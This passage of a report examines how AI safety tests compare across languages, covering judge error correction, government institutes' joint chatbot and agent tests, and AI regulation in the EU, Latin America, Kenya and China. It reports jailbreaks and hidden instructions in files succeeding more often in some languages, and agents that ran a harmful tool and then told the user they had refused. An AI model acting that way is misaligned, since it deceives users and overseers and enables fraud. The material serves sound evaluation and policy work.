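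In the first row, most prompts that fail in English also fail in Spanish, so pairing removes much of the uncertainty. In the second row, the overlap is about what chance would produce, so pairing does not reduce the uncertainty. Readers cannot tell from the two percentages alone which row applies, so testers should publish the results for each prompt.

Al Sahili and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to account for each prompt being tested in both languages. They repeatedly draw prompts at random, keeping each prompt's results together, and record how much the gap between the languages varies.

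Repeating prompts is no substitute for using more prompts. Thirty prompts run ten times each produce 300 responses but cover only 30 requests.

### Judge error: a second invented example

Now suppose an automated judge reports that 12% of responses are unsafe both in English and in a local language. The apparent gap is zero. Whether it really is zero depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. This formula corrects the reported rate:

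*corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Let specificity be 98% in both languages, and let sensitivity be 95% in English but only 70% in the local language.

*English: (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.93 = 10.8%*

*Local language: (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.68 = 14.7%*

Counting 1,000 responses in each language shows how two different rates can look the same.

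| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 108 | 147 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 102 | 103 |
| Safe but flagged by mistake | 18 | 17 |
| All flagged | 120 | 120 |

False alarms can instead inflate the measured rate. If the judge had 95% sensitivity but only 92% specificity in the local language, the same measured rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of about 4.6%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use this 1978 formula with language-model judges. People label a set of responses that the judge has also scored, and the tester estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its scores with their labels. The confidence interval has to reflect the size of both the main test and this labelled set.

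With 300 prompts per language, and 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled responses in each, the correction method gives intervals for the unsafe response rate of about 5% to 16% in English and 7% to 22% in the local language. There may be a gap between the languages, but these results don't prove it. Labelling also takes a lot of work, because at these rates people would have to read about 700 to 900 randomly chosen responses to find 100 unsafe ones.

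Testers need to measure the judge's errors separately for each language and, where they can, for each model. In the example, reusing the English error rates would give 10.8% in both languages and hide the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such reuse can also reverse a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, a judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Using one set of error rates for both made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the same formula applies to both.

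### What counts as a successful attack

The correction assumes that everyone agrees on what an unsafe response is. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Of the rest, 23 gave no definition, and most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model.

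The team ran eight common automated scoring methods on the same 1,040 English responses from two older Llama models under one attack. A person judged the attack successful on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's. The attack success rates from the automated methods ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

Two scoring methods ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. One classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the difference found with OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

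Some differences between scoring methods are errors, but others reflect different definitions of a successful attack. A method can measure whether the model did what was requested or whether the output could cause harm. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obviously absurd headline, the attack succeeds by the first definition but not by the second, because the headline would fool nobody. The simplest method only searches for English refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Used unchanged on another language, it would count nearly every refusal in that language as a successful attack.

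The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3% from the same ratings. Only one person labelled the responses, and the experiment covers only English, so it does not show how the methods would differ in Spanish.

Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each attempt has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only when the studies aim to measure comparable things and each measures them accurately. They liken the common mistake of ignoring these conditions to comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with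 another's two-year rate.

The same problem affects two Spanish results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues found 11.4% in Mexican Spanish, and *XL-SafetyBench* reports 1.3% for Spain. The two tests used different attacks and definitions of success, so the figures do not show that the model is safer in Spain than in Mexico.

### What to demand of a published comparison

A reader should expect a comparison between languages to include at least:

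- the number of prompts in each language, and how many responses were unsafe, refused or unusable
- who or what translated the prompts, how many translations the team dropped, and what bilingual reviewers found in a sample
- the definition of an unsafe response, with the cutoff, the number of attempts and the treatment of unusable responses
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity against native speakers in each language
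- a confidence interval for the gap that takes the pairing into account, and preferably the result for every prompt

If the judge's error rates in the local language are unknown, a gap of a few points between languages could be real or could come entirely from the scoring. A gap of 40 points is harder to attribute to scoring alone, because the judge would have to flag a large share of safe responses in one language or miss a large share of unsafe ones in the other. A native speaker could usually detect a fault that large by reading a few dozen responses.

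## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Several governments have pooled their native speakers through NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, to test the same models in many languages. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the United States took part in two joint exercises in 2025, one on chatbots and one on AI agents.

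### How the multilingual exercise worked

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore's institute led in the period up to February 2025. The test began with 699 English prompts from three public collections. The largest group is 251 jailbreaks, which are meant to make the model break a rule it has just received, for example by revealing a password. Another 148 prompts concern privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property have 100 each. The collections also include harmless prompts that resemble ordinary questions.

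The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Nine full translations would make 6,291 prompts, which fits the published figure of more than 6,000. The institutes tested the models on fewer prompts, because Canada's institute prepared only 148 in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, with no jailbreaks in either language.

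Singapore then ran the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model, the automated judge, labelled whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An acceptable response is relevant and doesn't enable or encourage harm, so a model can pass without refusing. For jailbreaks, the judge answered a specific question about each response, such as whether it revealed the password. Singapore sent the responses and the judge's labels to the other institutes, whose native speakers added their own labels and comments. The published acceptability rates use the human labels.

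### Small average gaps, larger gaps under attack

On average, the raters accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. In every language, the acceptance rate was above 80% for the first model and above 60% for the second, and within roughly 10 to 15% of the rate in English.

A gap of that size can still mean many more unsafe responses. If 88% of a model's responses were acceptable in English and 75% in another language, the share of unacceptable responses would more than double, from 12% to 25%.

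The averages also combine very different risks. Safeguards were strongest for intellectual property in most languages and weakest for jailbreaks, where acceptability was only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Japan's institute reports that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time. The 63.7% rate means only about 36% of responses were acceptable, well below the 50% in the main findings. Japan also ran the Japanese test itself, so the two figures may come from different runs.

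Korea's institute compared the responses to the same jailbreaks in Korean and English. It counted 127 cases in which the content of the responses differed and the jailbreak succeeded in only one language. That language was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance, so the models were very probably more vulnerable to these jailbreaks in Korean.

Overall acceptability in French differed from English by only about one percentage point, but that average combines larger gaps in opposite directions. Both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaks, and 6 to 8 points better in French on a set of 36 privacy prompts. With so few prompts, the French advantage on privacy is only two or three responses per model.

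Jailbreak scores also partly measure a model's ability. Some of these attacks encode a question on a forbidden topic. In one French case, the model passed because it decoded the question wrongly and never reached the forbidden topic.

The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. Acceptability in English was about 8% lower than in the best other language for one model and about 14% lower for the other. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the gap, since one of the nine will usually score well partly by luck. Raters noted that English responses often gave a warning and then supplied the information anyway. Some responses in other languages may have looked safer because the model misread the prompt. In one Telugu case, a model garbled the names of a student and a school, then declined to share private information about the student.

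The models also often answered in the wrong language. One model gave more than 75% of its responses to Telugu prompts in English, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. For Japanese, 62% of responses to the largest group of non-jailbreak prompts were in English. A model that switches to English may use behaviour it learned in English, so a small safety gap between English and Telugu prompts does not show that the model would be as safe when answering in Telugu.

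### What the automated judge missed

The judge's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. In four of the ten languages, they differed in no more than 5% of cases. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

These percentages overstate how well the judge found unsafe responses. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 Japanese prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property.

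| Responses to 400 Japanese prompts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Flagged by the judge but acceptable to people | 0 | 0 |

The judge and the raters agreed on acceptability for 90% of Model 1's responses and 95% of Model 2's, but the judge flagged only 51% and 37% of the unacceptable ones. Agreement was still high because most responses were acceptable. Without human raters, Japan would have reported unacceptable rates of about 10% and 3% instead of 20% and 7.5%.

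The judge also missed 85 refusals by Model 1 and 74 by Model 2. Farsi raters found that it recognised a refusal only when the refusal came at the start of the response. The institutes observed that models tend to avoid blunt refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, which they attribute to local norms of politeness. An automated count of refusals could therefore make a model look less cautious in one language only because it refuses less directly.

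The disagreement between people and the judge may be larger than the published figures. Raters could see the judge's verdict and the model's name when rating, which may have led them to agree with the judge. Korea's institute reports that its four reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their labels, and that they occasionally reconsidered after seeing the judge's output.

### A prompt that was no longer a valid test

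Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts in the variety used in Hong Kong, but assessed the responses for Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. Under Canadian law, some prompts no longer tested for misuse.

One of them concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, after 50 years. A model that reproduced the poem for a user in Canada would therefore not infringe copyright, and a model that refused on copyright grounds would be over-refusing. A tester who kept the original label would score both responses wrongly. The label would be correct until the end of 2035 in a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death.

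The expected answer to this prompt was wrong, so a better translation could not have fixed the problem. The problem could also have affected the Cantonese results more than those in other languages, because 100 of the 148 Cantonese prompts were about intellectual property.

A joint test in Spanish would have the same problem across about 20 countries. Mexico, Peru and Spain could share most of the translated prompts but would need separate, dated answer keys for subjects such as copyright, defamation and elections.

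### Two models, few raters and no Spanish

The multilingual results come from a single run in each language. The institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent, but they did not repeat it in Kiswahili or Telugu, where responses were less coherent. Most languages had few raters, and Farsi and Telugu had only one each.

Both models are now old, and neither represents the closed commercial products that many people use. The prompts and translations are also public, so developers could train later models on them.

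Translation also introduced errors. In a prompt asking for help to "forge" handwriting, the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds much less harmful. The Telugu team translated some prompts from an English version of a Japanese original, so any mistake in the first translation carried over to the second.

Neither Spanish nor Portuguese was among the ten languages. The institutes chose languages in which their own members had fluent speakers, and no Latin American country belongs to the network. The European Union took part, but the only EU language tested besides English was French, which France contributed.

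### Why the results look milder than the jailbreak studies

Academic experiments have found much larger gaps for some models, as Atil and colleagues did for Llama 8B in Swahili. The joint exercise found smaller gaps partly because it used a different mix of prompts. It included harmless prompts, which raise acceptability in every language and so narrow the gaps, and its overall rates average jailbreaks with four other categories. But on jailbreaks alone, one model had a gap of 37 points between English and Japanese.

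The choice of languages also matters. French, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin have plenty of digital text. The exercise included no language comparable to Zulu, where simply translating prompts often bypassed GPT-4's safeguards in 2023. Cantonese and Farsi might have shown larger gaps, but the exercise did not test them with jailbreak prompts.

Results vary just as much between models. A team that tested only the two closed models in Atil and colleagues' study would also have found small gaps for plain requests. Two models are too few to show which pattern is more typical.

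Finally, some of the scoring was lenient. The Telugu rater marked many responses as harmless because they were unrelated to the prompt. In one Cantonese case, a model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure but added a warning. The rater accepted the response, as the guidelines required, but questioned the rule. A stricter definition of an acceptable response would have lowered the share of responses accepted, though not necessarily by the same amount in every language.

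### Agents that handle money and private data

An AI agent is a model that plans and uses tools, such as an email account or a payment service, to carry out a task. The network published its test of agents at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. One strand, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

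Each language had 156 tasks and a set of simulated tools, so no agent could send real money or email. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained a harmful instruction. The agent passed if it neither acted on that instruction nor refused the user's request. The other 25 were harmless requests that needed care, such as sending a document when two contacts had the same name. To pass these, the agent had to finish the task safely or ask for clarification.

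Native speakers scored two agents. The larger one, a closed model, passed about 46% of tasks on average, from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one, an open model, averaged about 23%, from 14% to 35%. These rates cannot be compared directly with the much higher acceptability rates for chatbots, because an agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such failures.

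The larger agent did best in English, at 57%, and scored about 25 points lower in Telugu. The smaller one did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). With 156 tasks per language, a gap of up to about 11 points could be due to chance if the results were independent. Korea's institute instead compared 239 pairs of English and Korean results. In 50 pairs only the English result passed, and in nine only the Korean one did.

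Some failures clearly depended on the language. Both agents refused an English request to pose as a mobile operator's customer service and ask for a customer's PIN, but carried out the same request in Telugu.

Limited ability also prevented some harm. In Telugu, the larger agent began but did not finish the harmful activity in 36% of fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. The Farsi team found that the smaller agent resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was less able to follow them. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability improves. Regulators should therefore not count a partly completed fraud as evidence of a working safeguard.

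An agent's final message can also be misleading. Korean raters found some agents that warned against a task and then did it, and others that ran a harmful tool and then told the user they had refused. A judge that read only the final message would miss these false refusals, so the exercise scored the whole sequence of actions.

### Where automated scoring of agents failed

Two automated judges scored the same tasks. After feedback from the first exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts separate from the raters' main worksheet. The better judge's verdicts differed from the human raters' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human raters, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

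The kind of task mattered as much as the language. Japan's institute published one judge's pass rates alongside the human ones. The counts below correspond to those percentages for one agent in English.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed, according to people | Passed, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, hidden harmful instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
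| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge and the raters reached the same overall pass rate, 56%, but the judge was too lenient on harmful requests and too strict on hidden instructions. A regulator who checked only the total would conclude that the judge was accurate. France's institute recommends reporting results separately for each kind of task and writing separate instructions for the judge.

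Canada's institute also tried a small model built to detect harmful prompts. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts in Telugu and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, but the institute does not report how many harmless requests the model would block.

The second strand, led by the United Kingdom, tested hacking skills. It varied settings such as randomness and the available tools but not the language, so it adds nothing about transfer. It does show the danger of relying on single runs, as the multilingual strand did. Two open models attempted each task ten times. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of tasks, and the other did so for 57%.

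### Tests since 2025

The network has since concentrated on guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that year, where the members discussed open problems in testing agents and presented their first guide to good practice. It lists the same ten members and announces no new joint test. The guide leaves out refusal tests and agent evaluations, which were the subjects of the two multilingual exercises.

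Singapore has continued to organise multilingual tests in Asia. In *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, describes an event where more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps in English and regional languages. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is weak evidence of a general gap between languages, because it concerns one person and one app. IMDA also does not say which language the participant tried first, and experience from the first attempt could have made the second easier.

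A summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes a smaller test by Singapore and South Korea. Agents carried out 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, and some completed the task correctly but mishandled data.

No Latin American government took part in these later tests, and their reports include no results for Spanish or Portuguese. The European Union could supply speakers of both languages for a future test.

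## What the law lets regulators require of an imported model

Both chatbots in the governments' multilingual test had downloadable weights, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission to test them. A regulator that wants to test a closed model or see the developer's own results needs the developer's consent or a legal power. The EU's AI Act gives European authorities broad powers of this kind, but its articles on data, accuracy and evaluation do not specify a language for testing.

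The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT can. An AI system is a product built with a model, such as an app. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the system's provider.

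### What applies in December 2026

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
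|---|---|
| Documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to evaluate those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
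| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The new ban is the rule now in force most directly relevant to safeguards. It covers systems intended to produce such material. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, it also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material and lack adequate safeguards. Refusal training and filters are among the possible safeguards listed in the recitals, and they should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

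Typing a request in Spanish requires no technical modification, so a provider whose image generator refuses a request in English but fulfills it in Spanish would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. This is an interpretation of the recitals, and no court has settled the point because the ban is too new.

### Duties that depend on the place of use

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. The article does not mention language, but a provider that tested a Spanish benefits system only in English would struggle to meet this standard.

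The same reasoning could extend to Catalan, Basque and Galician. Spanish administrative law lets people deal with state offices in a co-official language in the regions where that language is co-official. If a provider offers its system for use in those offices, the system's intended purpose arguably includes use in that language.

*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't have to give a separate figure for each language. Suppose a system gets 97% of 900 English test cases right and 87% of 100 Spanish ones. The provider could declare an overall accuracy of 96%, which would not show a Spanish ministry that the error rate is more than four times as high in Spanish as in English. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial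 Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the related rules for general-purpose models.

The Act is more specific about the language of documents. Article 13 requires instructions that the deployer can understand, and a recital leaves the choice of language to each member state. Under Article 21, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must give an authority documents demonstrating conformity, written in a language the authority easily understands. The member state chooses that language from the official languages of the EU institutions, which include Spanish but not Catalan, Basque or Galician. A provider could meet this duty by translating a report on English tests into Spanish.

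### What AESIA supervises and what the Commission supervises

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, is one of the country's market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. It does not supervise every AI system in Spain, because Article 74 of the EU AI Act generally assigns high-risk systems used in financial services to the financial supervisor, and those used in policing, migration and justice to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies.

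Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as AI built into a very large online platform or search engine. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority normally supervises a Spanish company's app built on an OpenAI model.

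If AESIA found that ChatGPT broke the Act when used in Spanish, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The request must name the company and set out the facts, the rules it may have broken and the reasons for suspicion. A well-documented test in Spanish could supply those facts. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why.

For high-risk systems it supervises, a national authority can demand full access to the documentation and the training and test data. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. The EU's general law on product checks also lets authorities acquire products under a cover identity and examine them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. AESIA could therefore test a product as an ordinary customer would see it. These powers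 will be of limited use for high-risk systems until the postponed duties begin.

The Commission has much deeper access to general-purpose models. It can demand documents under *Article 91* (European Commission). If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* (European Commission). Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*).

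The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what that access can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the servers that run it
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during an interaction
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

With this access, the Commission's experts could repeat the refusal-direction experiments on closed models, which outside researchers have been unable to do. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would stop the company from collecting the test prompts and training on them. It can appoint independent experts after considering any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not mention the language of the tests, so the Commission may test in Spanish but has no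 duty to.

### AESIA's technical guides

In December 2025 AESIA published guides to the Act based on Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies tried out the rules under official supervision. They include an introductory guide to roles and supervision and a guide to technical documentation. AESIA (2025) states in its guide to robustness that the document is not binding and neither replaces nor develops the law. The guides therefore cannot create a duty to test in Spanish or a co-official language.

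They can still influence what companies test. The robustness guide, for example, describes a system that identifies false police reports. It says the system's output should stay stable when the wording of a report changes slightly, so that a single keyword cannot make the system dismiss a true report. It proposes checking this with slightly altered versions of existing reports. The example does not mention language, but a provider could use the same method to compare a report in Spanish with its Catalan translation.

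AESIA said it would update the guides once the Digital Omnibus passed. The robustness guide refers to a European standard on accuracy and robustness that is still in preparation. If that standard required results for each language, it would have more legal effect than a guide, because companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

### A foreign model in a benefits assistant

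Suppose a software firm in Seville builds an assistant on a model from a company in California. A Spanish ministry uses the assistant to read Spanish-language applications for minimum income benefits and recommend who qualifies. The EU AI Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the firm is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. We assume that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is the responsible authority.

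| Who | Must show what | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian company | The model's capabilities and limits | Seville firm | August 2025 |
| Californian company | Documents and, on request, access to the model | AI Office | August 2026 |
| Seville firm | Instructions with declared accuracy | Ministry | December 2027* |
| Seville firm | Proof of conformity, in Spanish, and its test data | AESIA | December 2027* |
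| Ministry | That a high-risk AI system helped with the decision | Applicants | December 2027* |

*If the assistant is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A ministry that launched it in November 2027 would have more than two and a half extra years to comply.

The Seville firm has to prove that the assistant works in Spain, but the Californian company holds most of the information about the model. If AESIA cannot finish its investigation without more of that information, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. If the Californian company never produced Spanish results, the AI Office would have none to supply, and AESIA would have to judge the assistant on the Seville firm's own tests.

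The ministry can act before 2027 by making Spanish test results, broken down by type of error, a condition of the contract and requiring new results whenever the model changes. A buyer in a country without an AI law can do the same, although a small buyer may have little influence over a large foreign supplier.

Small changes to the example change who is responsible:

- If the ministry bought the finished assistant from the Californian company, the AI Office would supervise the company, and Spanish authorities would still supervise the ministry.
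- If the ministry used an ordinary chatbot to assess eligibility, it could itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties.
- If the assistant only explained the rules to applicants, it would probably not be high-risk. The main duty would be to make clear that users are talking to an AI system, even though a wrong answer about a deadline could cost someone their benefits.

A provider whose system falls within a listed use can also argue that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment before launch, and the authority can ask to see it.

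### Brazil, Peru, Chile and Colombia

Several Latin American countries have followed the EU's approach, but most of their comprehensive AI rules are not yet law. In June 2026, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported that an AI bill was before Chile's Congress and that Brazil had similar draft legislation. In October, *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región* (Where AI regulation in the region is heading), by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, found that comprehensive proposals in Brazil, Colombia and Peru were stalling or shrinking while narrower laws advanced.

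Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's version would require impact assessments for high-risk systems and give the data protection authority, ANPD, a central role. Until the bill becomes law, regulators have to rely on existing powers. Under Brazil's data protection law, ANPD can audit automated decisions for discrimination if a company refuses to explain them, citing trade secrecy. That power could help with a biased benefits system, but not with a chatbot that gives instructions for fraud.

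Peru passed an AI law, Law 31814, in 2023 and issued a detailed regulation in 2025. The International Bar Association describes a system of risk levels in which AI used for hiring or dismissal is high-risk and requires human oversight, record-keeping and transparency about the algorithm. Such records could help a regulator investigate a complaint, but they are not test results. The 2023 law itself does not require testing in Spanish, Quechua or Aymara.

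Chile and Colombia also rely on data protection law for now. Chile's new law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, creates a dedicated agency and covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile. Colombia's law mainly covers data processing on Colombian territory, so it is harder to apply to a model that runs on servers abroad.

### Kenya and China

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets the Data Commissioner audit the systems of organisations that process personal data. The Act also covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. The Commissioner could examine how a foreign chatbot handles its users' medical questions, but the audit power concerns data protection, not the safety of the chatbot's medical advice.

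China has a direct testing regime. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. Officials can also demand explanations of a service's training data and algorithms, and have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

Under 2024 guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit checks for over-refusal, which few safety tests outside English measure. But the harms listed in the guidance include political content that the government forbids, so a model can pass partly by censoring its answers. DeepSeek R1 censored its answers in this way in the Spanish red-teaming sessions.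 A government that requires tests for local harms can use them to protect the public, to control what people read, or both.

### The powers compared

The table shows the main powers relevant to an imported model. For Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Kenya, the powers listed come from data protection law and cover only the processing of personal data.

| Jurisdiction | In force? | Authority | Can it demand test results? | Can it test? | Language of testing | Reach over foreign developers |
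|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, high-risk systems | Main duties from December 2027 | AESIA and others | Yes, with test data | Yes | Not named; data must suit the place of use | Yes, if the system is on the EU market |
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | Yes | Yes, including the weights | Not named | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| Brazil | AI bill: no; data law: yes | ANPD | Information on automated decisions | Audits for discrimination | Not named | Yes, if the company serves people in Brazil |
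| Peru | AI law and regulation: yes | Digital government secretariat | Records for high-risk uses | Not stated in the 2023 law | Not named in the 2023 law | Not stated in the 2023 law |
| Chile | AI bill: no; data law: due December 2026 | New data protection agency | Information on data processing | No specific AI testing power | Not named | Yes, if the company serves people in Chile |
| Colombia | General AI law: no; data law: yes | Superintendence of Industry and Commerce | Information on data processing | No specific AI testing power | Not named | Limited |
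| Kenya | Data law: yes | Data Commissioner | Information on data processing | Audits of data systems | Not named | Yes, if it processes data of people in Kenya |
| China | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and others | Yes, through security assessments | Inspections | Not named; harms follow Chinese law | Yes, by blocking |

### Should the law require local tests?

Supporters of a duty to test locally can point to failures that English tests miss, such as the attack that almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but sometimes did in Spanish. The expected answer in a translated test can also be wrong for the country, as the governments found with a copyright prompt. The case is strongest for public services, because people applying for a benefit cannot switch to a competitor with a better model.

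Opponents cite cost and delay. The EU's experience gives them some support, since the EU acknowledged that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparation had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The International Bar Association reports concern that Latin American countries may lack the resources to implement rules modelled on the EU's.

A native speaker who spends three minutes labelling each of 900 responses would need 45 hours. At the $19 to $54 an hour that RTP-LX reports paying professionals, this would cost about $860 to $2,400. Writing good prompts, hiring specialists and checking the automated judge would add to that. The total would be small for a large developer but could matter to a local start-up, especially if it had to repeat the test for every update.

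Duplicate testing requirements could burden a developer more than any single test. If 20 Spanish-speaking countries each required their own 600 prompts, a developer would have to run 12,000. If they shared a core of 500 and each added 100 on local law and local harms, the total would be 2,500. The countries would have to agree on the core and accept one another's results, and native speakers in each country would still need to check the wording.

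A developer might also leave a small market rather than pay for tests there. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil in July 2024 after ANPD objected to its use of personal data for training, and later resumed them. That dispute was not about testing. A company would lose less by staying out of Paraguay, which has about 7 million people, than out of Brazil, which has more than 200 million. People in Paraguay could lose a useful service, or keep using it through an intermediary that is harder for the regulator to supervise.

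Companies also have an interest in exaggerating these costs. Derechos Digitales blames the stalled bills on lobbying by large technology companies and on geopolitical tensions (Rizzo 2026, *Regulación de la IA en América Latina*). Derechos Digitales is an advocacy group, but its assessment is a good reason to ask for figures when a company says it cannot afford a test.

A duty to disclose would avoid much of the cost. The developer would have to hand over any results it already has in the local language, with the prompts, scoring rules and exact model version, or state that it has none. This would not delay a launch, and even learning that nobody had tested the model in Spanish would help a buyer. But a developer could avoid bad results by not testing, so a law could require disclosure for all widely used models and also require local tests for uses such as benefits and health care.

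Neither duty works well for a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may have no office, customers or revenue in the country, and cannot recall copies that people already have. For such a model, the law would have to place the duty on the local company or public body that puts it into service. That organization can at least test its own product in the language its users speak.

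## Whether regulators in the Global South can run their own tests

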